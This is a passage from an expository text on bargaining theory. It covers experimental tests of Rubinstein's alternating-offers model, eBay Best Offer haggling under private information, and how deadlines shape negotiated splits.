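Many players also fail to do the reasoning that the equilibrium requires. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) ran three-round games in which an equal split was $2.50 and the equilibrium offer was $1.25, and recorded which amounts subjects looked at on a computer display. Most subjects did not look at the later rounds in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. Subjects offered an average of $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to computer players that they knew would play the equilibrium. Since few people would worry about being fair to a computer, concern for the other person probably accounts for only about 27 cents of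 the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and the equilibrium. After instruction in backward induction, offers to the computer players fell to $1.22. But when trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers fell only halfway from $2.11 to the equilibrium, so knowing the solution doesn't help much against an opponent who doesn't know it.

### Games with no fixed last round

Rubinstein's own game does not involve backward induction from a last round, so these failures do not directly refute his model. In 1990 Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal tested the version with no limit on rounds, using a pie of 60 Israeli shekels. Each subject played with three pairs of discount factors. The model predicts that player 1 gets 91% when the factors are 0.9 for him and 0.5 for player 2, 60% when both are 0.67, and 18% when they are 0.5 for him and 0.9 for player 2. According to Zwick and Mak, the average final offers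 to player 1 were in exactly the opposite order, with the highest when he was the more impatient player. The subjects did not change their behaviour with practice.

A rule of equal cash payments fits these data much better, and it can produce the reversed order. For example, if player 1's money keeps 90% of its value after one refused offer and player 2's keeps 50%, they take home equal cash when player 1 gets about 36% of the pie and player 2 gets about 64%. The more patient player gets the smaller share because their money has lost less value.

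The results were very different when each round cost a fixed sum. Rubinstein's model then predicts that the player with the lower cost gets everything or nearly everything, which should offend a fair-minded opponent more than any of the predictions above. Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal tested this with a pie of 30 shekels, charging one player 0.1 shekels per round and the other 2.5. After some practice, the player with the lower cost generally got what the model predicts.

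Weg and Zwick later ran a $20 game in which each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In half of the games, a player could also respond to an offer by quitting, in which case both got nothing and still bore the costs they had already run up. The threat to quit is not credible, so the theory predicts the same outcome with or without this option. When the low-cost player made the first offer, that player got at least 80% of the pie in 59% of games without the quit option and in none of the games with it. Yet the high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

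Zwick and Mak conjecture that people find some advantages more legitimate to exploit than others, and that they act less fairly when fairness costs them more money. They accept that the same person may act as a gamesman in one game and a fairman in another. Their conjecture fits the evidence, but it is hard to test without predicting which advantages people will find legitimate.

The strategic theory has had other successes in the laboratory. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle behind Aruna's outside offer, that an outside option matters only if its owner would take it. This principle predicted deals better than the conventional assumption that outside options always count.

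### Unequal patience after practice against a computer

If people bring a habit of equal division into the laboratory, an experimenter might replace it with a different one. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) tried this in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* before letting people bargain with each other. In the design, which Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) describe in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, each subject played 8 practice games against a computer and then 16 against other people. A coin toss decided who made each offer, but this does not essentially change Rubinstein's result.

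Player 2 gained one unit of money for every two that player 1 gave up. With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, Rubinstein's solution gives player 1 eight units and player 2 two. With the factors swapped, each gets four. During practice, the computer steered some groups towards the 8–2 deal and others towards the 4–4 deal. Each kind of practice preceded games with each pair of discount factors.

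| Practice deal | Rubinstein's solution | Agreements between people |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 4–4 | Stayed near 4–4 |
| 8–2 | 4–4 | Moved steadily towards 4–4 |
| 4–4 | 8–2 | Moved very little towards 8–2 |
| 8–2 | 8–2 | Stayed around 7–2.5 |

The groups in the second and fourth rows had the same practice target, and both started with player 1 getting more than seven. They differed only in their discount factors, but one group drifted to equality and the other did not. A fixed taste for equal payoffs cannot explain that difference. However, the group in the third row, which had an equal split it could keep, did not move toward Rubinstein's solution.

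Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson fitted the data with a model in which players base their next offer on recent agreements instead of reasoning about the whole game. The model predicted fairly well which way opening proposals would move. They had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers to get the size of the movements right.

Binmore and Swierzbinski argue that fairness here is a social norm that people learned elsewhere and can unlearn. In their model, some players start out committed to a customary split but may become strategic each time they see a refusal. Committed players can change how strategic players behave even if their commitment is temporary, because a strategic player can do better by offering the customary split to someone who might insist on it. When half the players start out committed and a tenth never change, the model produces much the same pattern as the data.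 However, Binmore and Swierzbinski had to assume that players give up an equal split more slowly than an unequal one, which is close to assuming that a fairness theory is correct.

Practice does not always teach people to be strategic. In *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games* (2002), subjects played 48 games with changing pies, and experience had no major effect on how they played.

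### Delaying the payment

In all the experiments so far, a player who settled in round three got their money on the same day as one who settled in round one. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, object that subjects facing a shrinking pie multiply by a discount factor the experimenter chose and don't experience any impatience of their own. Using the same factor every round also assumes that people discount at a constant rate.

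Kim and colleagues kept the pie at $50 and delayed the payment. Their 348 subjects, students at the University of California, Irvine, each played 10 games, one of which counted for money. The games had no fixed last round, but each refusal carried a 25% risk that the game would end with nothing for either player. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal postponed a "weekly" player's payment by a week and a "monthly" player's by a month. Both players knew who had which delay. Since the delays were assigned at random, the two groups should have been equally patient and fair-minded by nature.

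| Pairing | Average share demanded in opening offers |
|---|---|
| Weekly against monthly | Weekly 54.1%, monthly 52.1% |
| The same, but both wait an extra week for any payment | Weekly 53.2%, monthly 53.2% |
| Weekly against weekly, but one waits an extra week for any payment | No extra wait 51.9%, extra wait 53.3% |

In the first pairing, weekly players demanded more, as Rubinstein's model predicts, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference grew with practice to 3.2% of the pie, or $1.60. Even so, about half of all opening offers were equal splits. The average demand across the whole experiment was 53%, compared with the 57% an opener would get if two equally placed players cared only about the 25% risk.

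The third pairing tests whether people discount at a constant rate. If they do, an extra week's wait on every possible deal should make no difference. People with a present bias put an additional discount on anything they can't have immediately. Suppose a week's delay multiplies the value of money by δ, and the loss of immediacy multiplies it by a further β, which is less than 1. For a player who could be paid today, money that arrives in a week is worth βδ of its value. For a player who has to wait a week either way, refusing means waiting two weeks instead of one, so β applies to both payments and cancels out. The player who could be paid today therefore loses more by refusing, and an opponent who understands this can demand more. The players with the extra wait did demand more, as present bias predicts.

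Fairness might also explain this result. In the third pairing, one player is paid a week later than the other, so a fair-minded player might think the later payment should be larger. Kim and colleagues reply that many players without the extra wait should then have offered more than half. Only about 9% did so in the first five games and 4% in the last five, so fairness is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could still explain part of it.

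The second pairing also fits the theory poorly, since weekly players should have kept their advantage when both sides waited an extra week. A difference reappears if one counts only demands for more than half the pie. Kim and colleagues suspect that the more complicated delays were less obvious to the subjects, or that the differences became too small to detect.

The players' own patience mattered less than the delays everyone could see. When the experimenters measured some subjects' time preferences after the games, patient people tended to demand more, but the correlations were very weak. An earlier experiment by Paola Manzini (2001) also used real delays and told proposers their opponents' measured discount factors, but opening offers were essentially unrelated to those factors.

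### Fairness or poorly induced patience

The experiments leave two main explanations for the failure of Rubinstein's predictions. People may care about how the other side treats them, or the earlier designs may not have given participants the time preferences the theory needs.

Fairness explains the large number of equal splits under both methods and the reversed order in the games over 60 shekels. It also explains disadvantageous counter-offers, which a failure to induce the intended level of patience does not. With a shrinking pie, a player who turns down £3 and asks for £2.50 would receive either sum on the same day, so patience cannot explain the choice. But a constant dislike of inequality does not explain why players accepted extreme splits when each round cost a fixed sum, or why an unused right to quit made such a difference.

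The complaint that earlier designs only simulated the cost of delay is more convincing as an explanation for missing effects of patience. Patient players had an advantage when delays were real but a disadvantage in the 60-shekel games, and present bias could not have appeared in a design that imposed constant discounting. However, the fixed-cost games also simulated the cost of delay, and the theory predicted their results well.

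Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of shrinking pies and delayed payments in games with a known end after two or three rounds. With a shrinking pie, adding a third round should have reduced the first offer from 40% to 16% of the pie, but offers averaged 42% with two rounds and 43% with three. With delayed payments, it should have reduced the offer from about 84% to 11%, but the averages were 46% and 45%. Making player 2 more patient raised offers by about three percentage points under either method, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether chance could explain the increase. In an online version with a week between rounds, first offers were still between 43% and 45%.

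More realistic delay did not bring offers much closer to the equilibrium, which suggests that unrealistic delay is not the main problem. Present evidence suggests instead that most deals are near an even split because players resist unequal offers and have limited foresight. A difference in patience between the players shifts the deal from there by a few per cent when it is easy to see. These effects were measured among students bargaining over small sums, and Kim and colleagues regard measuring them in natural negotiations as the next step.

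## Haggling on eBay when neither side knows the other's limit

Since 2005, eBay sellers have been able to list an item at a fixed price and invite lower offers through a system called Best Offer. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 25 million listings on which a buyer and a seller bargained this way. The two sides bargained only over price, and neither knew the other's reservation value.

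### The rules of Best Offer

The listed price is in effect the seller's first offer. The buyer can pay it or propose less. The seller can then accept, decline or make a counter-offer, to which the buyer can respond in the same way. If the seller declines without a counter-offer, the buyer may try again, and can still pay the listed price at any time. In 2012–13, when the negotiations in the data took place, each side could make up to three offers besides the listed price (eBay later raised the limit to five), and each offer expired after 48 hours.

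Unlike Rubinstein's game, haggling on eBay has a last round, but only about 1% of negotiations reached it. Both sides also have outside options, since the buyer can look at other listings and the seller can wait for other buyers.

The working-paper version, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), gives figures for items listed at up to $1,000. The average listed price was $95, and the average first offer was 61% of the listed price. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers. About another 12% of negotiations ended in a deal after further offers, and about 55% ended without a deal. Agreed prices averaged 73% of the listed price.

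Stronger bargainers did better, as most theories predict. Backus and colleagues classed buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest delivery on offer. For used goods, these buyers paid less by about 7% of the item's usual fixed price, or 6% after adjusting for experience. New goods showed no clear difference. The measure is indirect, because someone who picks cheap delivery may be short of money rather than patient, and therefore have a lower limit. Experienced buyers also paid less for used goods. The fitted coefficients imply that doubling a buyer's past negotiations lowered the price by a little over 1% of the usual fixed price. Sellers with more experience generally got higher prices, and better outside options helped both sides.

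When an item was cheap, buyers were more likely to pay the listed price without haggling, and sellers were more likely to take the first offer. Backus and colleagues infer that haggling takes roughly the same time and effort whatever the item's price, as in Rubinstein's second version of the game. If so, people may bargain differently over a car than over the small sums used in laboratories.

### Why full information predicts neither delay nor breakdown

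Only the deals that sellers accepted at once fit Rubinstein's model. With full information, the buyer would immediately make the smallest offer that the seller would accept. If the seller's minimum were above the buyer's maximum, both would know that no deal was possible, so neither would start negotiating.

Agreement can be delayed even with full information in some variants of the game, such as those with a smallest unit of money. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) adds another case, in which players with certain unusual time preferences may settle late after gradually increasing offers. But it also proves that even a weak form of present bias, which experiments with delayed payments suggest people have, guarantees a single equilibrium with immediate agreement.

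Private information explains delay more naturally. A seller who doesn't know the most a buyer would pay can't calculate the right price, and she can't rely on asking him, because every buyer wants her to think his limit is low. She has to infer his limit from the offers he refuses or from how long he is willing to wait. Some first offers still succeed when limits are private, so the immediate deals on eBay are weak evidence that the parties knew each other's limits.

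### Screening by lowering the price

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a survey by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), includes a model in which a seller screens buyers by setting a series of prices that different buyers accept at different times. Suppose 80% of buyers value an item at $100 and the other 20% at $60. The seller knows these proportions but not which kind of buyer she is facing. The item is worth nothing to her if she keeps it. She makes all the offers, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

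In equilibrium, the seller asks for $64, and if the buyer refuses, she asks for $60 in the next round. A keen buyer gains $36 by paying $64. If he waits, he gains $40 one round later, which is also worth $36 to him now. So $64 is the most she can charge a keen buyer who expects the price to fall to $60. The other kind of buyer refuses $64 because the item is worth less than that to him, and the seller then learns his limit. Her expected revenue is 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 60, or $62, which is $2 more than she would get by asking for $60 at the start.

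The seller would do much better, earning $80 on average, if she could ask for $100 and never lower the price. But if only keen buyers paid $100, she would infer from a refusal that the buyer would pay at most $60, and she would then want to sell at that price. Keen buyers foresee this, so they refuse to pay $100 too. Her threat to hold out is not credible, just like the threat to reject £1 in the ultimatum game.

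The seller lowers her price in more steps when she thinks more buyers are keen. If 90% are keen, she starts at $67.60, which leaves a keen buyer indifferent between paying now and paying $60 two rounds later. Out of every 100 buyers, 75 accept this price, 15 pay $64 in the second round, and 10 pay $60 in the third. If fewer than 60% are keen, she asks for $60 immediately.

Screening of this kind takes little time when offers can follow each other quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round and 80% keen buyers, the opening price is only $60.40, and the second offer comes almost at once. The economist Ronald Coase similarly conjectured that a monopolist selling a durable good has to start near the lowest price if customers expect rapid price cuts. Impatience therefore probably does not explain much of the haggling on eBay, where people usually reply within hours and waiting that long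 for a $95 item matters little.

The model also leaves out the buyer's offers. Ausubel and colleagues describe a class of equilibria in which the buyer never makes a serious offer, even though both sides can make offers in quick succession. A generous offer would reveal that he is keen, and the seller would then hold out for more. He does better to make offers she is sure to refuse and wait for her price to fall. Buyers on eBay do make serious offers, since sellers accept a third of their first ones.

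### Signalling by waiting

A buyer can also use delay to show that his limit is low. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, a player who refuses an offer chooses how long to wait before making the next one, and nobody can make an offer in the meantime. Suppose a seller faces one of the same two kinds of buyer and is fairly sure that he is a keen one. She asks for $52.63, the price she would get from a keen buyer if she knew his limit. A keen buyer accepts, but a $60 buyer refuses, waits, and then offers $28.42, the amount he would offer if she knew his limit.

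The silence works as a signal only if it lasts long enough that a keen buyer would not copy it. He gains $47.37 by accepting the opening price and would gain $71.58 at the later one, so the wait has to reduce the later deal's value to him by 34%. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, that takes about four rounds. The $60 buyer is willing to wait that long because he would gain only $7.37 by accepting the opening price, while the later deal is worth about $21 to him even after the delay. Delay can distinguish the two buyers because the one with more to gain from the purchase loses more by waiting.

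This arrangement works only if neither side can end the silence early. Once the buyer goes silent, the seller knows that the buyer's limit is $60, and both would prefer to trade at $28.42 immediately. But if they could resume talking, keen buyers would copy the silence, and the seller could no longer infer the buyer's limit from it.

In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) used the eBay data to test whether slow replies affect the other side. Buyers took an average of 6.1 hours to make a counter-offer, and sellers took 5.4. Comparing fast and slow replies directly could mislead, because people may reply more slowly about certain items or to certain opponents. They therefore used each person's speed in an earlier negotiation with someone else over a different item. That speed partly reflects how much time the person spent online, which should be unrelated to the current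 opponent.

When a seller took twice as long to reply, the buyer was 1.7 percentage points less likely to make another counter-offer, and the chance of a sale fell by 1.3 points. When a buyer took twice as long, the seller was 1.3 points more likely to accept. People with less to gain from a sale also appeared to wait longer, judging by the prices they offered. These results are consistent with signalling through delay, but Fong and Waisman could not establish that people delay on purpose. A slow reply might instead reveal patience, and a buyer who has waited a long time may have lost interest.

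### Why some worthwhile sales fail

Screening and signalling explain late agreement better than they explain breakdown. In the examples above, every buyer eventually gets the item. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile sales must fail, or at least happen late, under any bargaining procedure that meets these conditions:

- Each party's value for the item is private, independent of the other's, and could lie anywhere within a known range.
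- The ranges overlap, so that a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- The parties take part voluntarily and care only about their expected gains.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

Ausubel and colleagues explain the proof by starting from a scheme that does produce every worthwhile sale. Both parties report their values to a mediator. If the buyer's is higher, he pays the seller's reported value and she receives his. For example, if he reports $70 and she reports $40, he pays $40 and she gets $70. Neither can gain by lying, because a party's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price that party pays or receives.

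The mediator loses $30 because each party gains the full $30 that the sale creates. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the loss averages $16.67 per pair. An entry fee would not solve this, because a seller with a value near $100 or a buyer with a value near $0 expects to gain almost nothing and would refuse to pay. Charging these people less would not help either, because others would then misreport their values to get the lower fee. Any other procedure that completes every worthwhile sale must give the parties the same expected gains as this one does, apart from a fixed fee, so it has the same shortfall.

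With these ranges, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than $25. A simple game can achieve this: both parties simultaneously write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $40 writes $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 writes $48.33. Because each exaggerated in the hope of a better price, they lose a sale that would have been worth $20. The game captures 84% of the possible gains but misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, all of them worth $25 or less.

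The theorem does not apply when both parties know that a sale is worthwhile. In the screening example, a fixed price of $60 would always lead to an immediate sale, and the delay arises only because the seller tries to get more. The theorem also does not apply if the parties are unsure only of each other's patience, since both would accept any price between their known limits. The losses shrink quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market.

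Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimated how many worthwhile sales fail on eBay. They couldn't observe people's limits, so they drew inferences from what people offered, accepted and refused. For example, a buyer who offers $70 presumably values the item at $70 or more, and a seller who accepts $80 presumably values it at $80 or less. They added some milder assumptions, such as that buyers who value an item more tend to make higher first offers. For one popular mobile phone, the parties agreed in 27.6% of negotiations, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8%. At least 46% of the worthwhile sales therefore failed. The median across the 36 products studied was at least 37%.

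These estimates depend on the added assumptions. Under only the weakest assumptions, the data are compatible with anything from no lost sales to a great many. The estimates also count a sale as lost when one buyer and one seller fail to agree, even if both soon trade with someone else. A failure rate of 37% doesn't prove that the bargaining procedure is bad, since even the best procedure in the $0–$100 example misses a larger proportion.

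### Hidden types and many equilibria

People can also hide their patience or deadlines. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied hidden patience. Suppose player 1's discount factor is 0.9, while player 2's is either 0.9 or 0.8, and only player 2 knows which. Under full information, player 1 would ask the patient type for 0.526 of the pie and the impatient type for 0.714. An impatient player 2 therefore has reason to refuse a large demand in order to seem patient. Player 1 must choose between a modest demand that both types would accept and a larger one that the patient type would refuse. The right choice depends on how likely player 1 thinks each type is.

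Rubinstein proved that player 1's initial belief typically determines a single equilibrium, but only within a restricted class of equilibria. Without such a restriction there are usually many, because the players' moves depend on their beliefs about each other. Game theorists require players to update those beliefs by the rules of probability after any offer that some type of player might be expected to make. Those rules don't determine what a player should conclude from an offer that no type was expected to make.

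Suppose the seller expects keen and less keen buyers alike to open at $40. If a buyer opens at $35 instead, the seller may conclude that the buyer is keen but bluffing, and hold out for a high price. Fear of that reaction can keep both kinds of buyer at $40. The same reasoning may work for an opening offer of $30, so the theory does not determine which offer buyers will make.

Tsoy (2018), in *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure*, uses the term "optimistic conjectures" for a player's belief, after an unexpected move, that the opponent is the weakest possible type. When offers are frequent, this belief leaves the player who made the move with the smallest share possible in any equilibrium, which deters departures from many patterns of play. As a result, many equilibria can exist even if each party can estimate the other's value almost exactly, whereas Rubinstein's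 1982 model predicts only one.

Both sides on eBay have private information and make offers. Freyberger and Larsen note that nobody has worked out the full set of equilibria for such a game. Private information can therefore explain delay and breakdown in general, but it rarely yields a prediction precise enough to refute with data.

### Concessions and halfway offers

According to Backus and colleagues, existing theories did not account for how eBay users make concessions. Buyers' and sellers' offers move closer together gradually, and when one side concedes more, the other tends to concede more in return. In negotiations that ended when the seller accepted the buyer's second offer, the listed price averaged about $120 and the first offer about $75. The seller then came down by about $13, and the buyer went up by about $12. When the seller declined the second offer, she had typically come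 down by less than $6, although the buyer had gone up by about $14.

Gradual concessions alone are easier to explain. Tsoy constructed equilibria in which both sides start from extreme prices and slowly converge. But in those equilibria every type of seller makes the same series of offers, as does every type of buyer, and the types differ only in when they give in. Neither side rewards the other for conceding more than expected.

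People's willingness to reciprocate also has limits. In *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2022) used the same data to study sellers who answered the buyer's first offer by repeating the listed price. Only 1.3% of the counter-offers they examined repeated it. Sellers did this most often when the buyer's offer was very low or very close to the listed price. They may have responded this way to generous offers because they expected those buyers to pay in full. These sellers reached fewer agreements, and when they did agree, their prices were not significantly different from other sellers' prices.

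Late breakdown is harder to explain. If delay is the only cost of bargaining, nobody has a strong reason to walk away. If each round has a fixed cost, people with poor prospects should leave at the start. In Perry's 1986 model of this kind, a sale happens in the first round or not at all. On eBay, by contrast, Backus and colleagues found that 58% of buyers ended the talks after receiving a first counter-offer. Of the few buyers who received the seller's third and final counter-offer, 69% turned it down.

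Buyers and sellers tended to favor offers halfway between the last two. If a seller lists an item at $100 and a buyer offers $60, the halfway counter-offer is $80. Sellers' most common first counter-offer was the halfway one, and buyers most often opened at half the listed price. About 7% of all offers were almost exactly halfway, and these were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than their price alone would predict. A buyer was more likely to accept $80 than a slightly better price such as $79.

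A buyer who cares only about money should prefer $79, unless he takes it as a sign that the seller will go lower still. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, showed that halfway offers can form an equilibrium between rational players with private information, but many other equilibria exist, and the result doesn't explain why people settle on this one. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), documents the same preference for halfway offers in negotiations over used cars, houses, insurance claims, trade tariffs and auto-rickshaw fares. These offers were also less likely to make the other side walk away. The range of settings makes a widespread social norm a more plausible explanation than a habit peculiar to eBay.

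The norm resembles the even splits seen in the laboratory, but it does not divide the gains equally. If the seller in the example would have taken $50 and the buyer would have paid $90, a price of $80 gives her $30 of the gain and him $10. Neither can see this, because each knows the other's offers but not the other's limit. A seller who lists the item at $110 instead of $100 raises the halfway point by $5 if the buyer's offer stays the same. Software trained to bargain on these listings for *The Science of the Deal* (2022) treated a buyer's offer as a signal of how much he would pay, which human sellers ignored.

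## Bargaining against a deadline

Rubinstein's players can bargain forever, but a concert ticket has to be sold before the concert, and a union and an employer usually want a new contract before the old one expires. A deadline gives the game a last round. If both players know when that round is and who makes the offer in it, they can find the result by backward induction.

### Reasoning back from the last round

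Suppose that two players have the same discount factor d and that a deal after round n is worth nothing. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, solve this game with the method Ståhl used in 1972, but they let players propose any share instead of choosing from Ståhl's fixed list of divisions.

The reasoning is the same as in the £10 laboratory games with a known end. With one round, player 1 takes the whole pie. With more rounds, the opener has to leave the other player d times what that player would keep by opening a game with one round fewer. Player 1 therefore keeps 1 − d with two rounds and 1 − d(1 − d), or 1 − d + d², with three. Each further round adds a term with the opposite sign, so the opener's share with n rounds is

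1 − d + d² − … (n terms) = (1 − (−d)ⁿ) / (1 + d).

The table applies this to Aruna's house, with a discount factor of 0.9 for both parties and Aruna making the first offer.

| Rounds | Who makes the last offer | Aruna's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aruna | 1 | £70,000 |
| 2 | Mohan | 0.1 | £52,000 |
| 3 | Aruna | 0.91 | £68,200 |
| 4 | Mohan | 0.181 | £53,620 |
| 5 | Aruna | 0.837 | £66,742 |
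| 10 | Mohan | 0.343 | £56,856 |
| 11 | Aruna | 0.691 | £63,830 |
| No limit | Nobody | 0.526 | £60,526 |

Adding a fourth round to a three-round negotiation costs Aruna more than £14,000, even though the two sides agree in round one in both cases.

When the horizon is short, making the last offer matters more than patience. A player with a discount factor of 0.8 who makes the first offer to a player with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.357 of the pie if there is no deadline. With three rounds, he also makes the last offer and gets 0.82. With nine rounds, he again makes the last offer and still gets more than half.

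A deadline can still matter when there is time for many offers. The formula depends on dⁿ, which is roughly the fraction of the pie's value that would remain at the deadline. Suppose the parties have one day to agree and a day's delay reduces the pie's value by 10%. Whether they have time for ten offers or a thousand, dⁿ is 0.9, and whoever makes the last offer gets about 95% of the pie. This advantage disappears only if waiting until the deadline would destroy most of the value.

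It also disappears if nobody knows who will make the last offer. If a coin toss picks the proposer in each round, both players expect half the pie from the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the opener then keeps 0.55 of the pie in any game with two or more rounds.

### A deadline that should reverse the split

In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) designed a game in which adding a deadline should move nearly all the money from one player to the other. Player 1 offers player 2 some of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. If player 2 refuses, player 1 can either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game with nothing for either player. Player 1 must keep at least one token, so the highest possible offer is 24.

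Without a time limit, player 2 should hold out for 24 tokens. Player 1's threat to stop making offers is not credible, because he would always rather make another offer and keep one token than get nothing. With a time limit, player 1 can wait until the last second and offer her a single token, which she should accept because there is no time for a better offer.

The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens with no time limit, 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit. The deadline lowered offers by about 3 tokens instead of the predicted 23. It had a larger effect when player 1 could turn to a second responder after failing to agree with the first. With this option, a three-minute limit lowered the average from 10.1 tokens to 7.1 in the last five of 25 games.

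Player 1 also sometimes carried out the supposedly empty threat to walk away. In the games with one responder and no time limit, proposers left with nothing 13% of the time. A responder who refused 13 tokens faced a nearly 20% risk that the proposer would walk away, so she was better off accepting 13 than holding out for 14.

### When each party hides its deadline

People often keep their deadlines to themselves. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm and the economist Nir Vulkan modeled this case in 1999. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings compare that model with their own in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*. In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, both parties know the size of the surplus and how likely each possible deadline is, but neither knows the other's actual deadline. They don't take turns, and either can make or accept an offer at any moment. In equilibrium,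 both demand the whole surplus until the first deadline arrives, when the party facing that deadline concedes everything.

To see why they don't compromise sooner, suppose that Aruna's and Mohan's deadlines are each equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten days, and that neither loses anything by waiting until then. A party with a deadline after day 5 would refuse to split the surplus evenly today, because that party has a better than even chance of outlasting the other and getting the whole £20,000. Only someone with a deadline in the first five days would agree. But if Aruna knows this, she can infer from Mohan's willingness to agree that his deadline is within five days. She should then wait him out if her own deadline is after day 2.5. Mohan can reason the same way, so only parties with deadlines before day 2.5 would agree, then only those before day 1.25, and so on until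 nobody would. The same reasoning rules out agreement on an uneven split.

Aruna might demand half as a final offer at her own deadline. However, she can't prove that this is her deadline, and Mohan will take any offer as a sign that she is about to give in completely. If she could prove it, and Mohan had no time to make a counteroffer, she would be making an ultimatum and could ask for nearly everything. An early deadline is therefore a weakness in this model mainly because it is hidden.

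The argument also holds only if the surplus loses value fairly slowly. If it lost half its value every day, even the party with the latest possible deadline would rather take half today than wait for a chance at the whole. Where Sandholm and Vulkan's result holds, a party's payoff doesn't depend on its discount factor, so patience doesn't affect the split as it does in Rubinstein's model.

Fatima and colleagues instead propose a model in which each party privately believes that the other has one of two possible deadlines. The party with the longer deadline still gets the whole surplus, but the cost of delay affects the payoffs again. The longer deadline confers this advantage partly because the model assumes that each party follows a schedule of offers that reaches its reservation value by its own deadline, so the party with less time must give in first.

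Parties who take turns making offers may also stay silent until a deadline. Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* describes two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their routes but have to calculate the routes while they bargain. An offer can reveal what its proposer has calculated so far. In equilibrium, the companies' programs calculate without making offers until the first deadline, so the bargaining reduces to a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

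#### Other partners

A party with little time left is less vulnerable if it could trade with someone else instead. Hurkens and Vulkan (2006), in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, model a market that pairs buyers and sellers at random in each period. The two traders in a pair know each other's deadlines, and a coin toss decides which of them makes the only offer. If they fail to agree, each trader who still has time left meets someone new in the next period.

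Suppose that half the traders have one chance left to make a deal, half have two, and waiting costs nothing. Traders with one chance then get 40% of the pie on average, and those with two get 60%. A trader with two chances can refuse an offer and still have one left, so a proposer has to offer that trader 40%. A trader on their last chance accepts any offer, but is the proposer half the time.

Deals can still come late in this market, even though traders hide no information from each other. Two traders with long deadlines may part without a deal because each hopes to meet someone with a short deadline. Hurkens and Vulkan show that pairing traders who have equal deadlines removes this delay. Traders with long deadlines would prefer a market that pairs people at random, but those with short deadlines would leave it for one that matches deadlines, and the others would have to follow.

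### Computing an equilibrium with one uncertain deadline

Software that negotiates by alternating offers needs a strategy for choosing offers when the opponent's deadline is uncertain. *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines* (Gatti, Di Giunta and Marino, 2008) addresses the case in which everyone knows the seller's situation but the seller is uncertain about the buyer's deadline. Earlier methods did not guarantee an equilibrium for every combination of values.

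One reason is that the buyer may need to be unpredictable. Suppose a buyer and a seller divide £100 over at most three rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9. The buyer proposes in rounds one and three, and the seller in round two. The seller thinks the buyer's last chance to agree is equally likely to be round two or round three.

A buyer with the late deadline can take the whole £100 in round three, so in round two he refuses anything below £90. A buyer with the early deadline accepts anything in round two. The seller therefore demands the whole £100 in round two if she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the deadline is early.

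In round one, a buyer with the early deadline can offer the seller £90, which she would accept even if she knew his deadline, and keep £10. A buyer with the late deadline does better to make a low offer and wait. If early buyers always offered £90, the seller would infer from a low offer that the deadline was late, and she would give the buyer a good deal. Early buyers would then want to make low offers too. But if they always did, the seller would learn nothing from a low offer. She would refuse it and demand everything in round two, and an early buyer would wish he had offered £90.

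No predictable plan works, so the early buyer has to randomise. If he makes the low offer one time in nine, exactly 10% of low offers come from early buyers. The seller is then indifferent between her two choices in round two, so she can randomise too, in proportions that keep the early buyer willing to randomise.

Gatti and colleagues' algorithm starts at the buyer's last possible deadline and works back to the opening offer. At each point in time, it applies either a rule that prescribes a single action or a rule that prescribes a probability for each of several actions. The two rules never apply at the same time, and Gatti and colleagues prove that together they always produce an equilibrium.

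If the parties' utilities are linear, the running time is proportional to the number of issues times the number of rounds. For long negotiations, it does not depend on how many deadlines the buyer might have. But the seller may be unsure about more than the deadline. Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano took up that problem in *Solving Strategic Bargaining with Arbitrary One–Sided Uncertainty*, when no known algorithm could handle uncertainty about several parameters at once.

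### Why deals come at the last minute

In theory, parties who know which round is the last should agree in the first, but many real negotiators settle near the end. Gneezy and colleagues note that unions and employers tend to reach agreement just before the old contract expires. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial. In experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that most agreements came shortly before the time limit, and that some pairs ran out of time without agreeing. When they changed the bargaining conditions, the timing of agreements changed much less than the terms.

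#### Offers that may arrive too late

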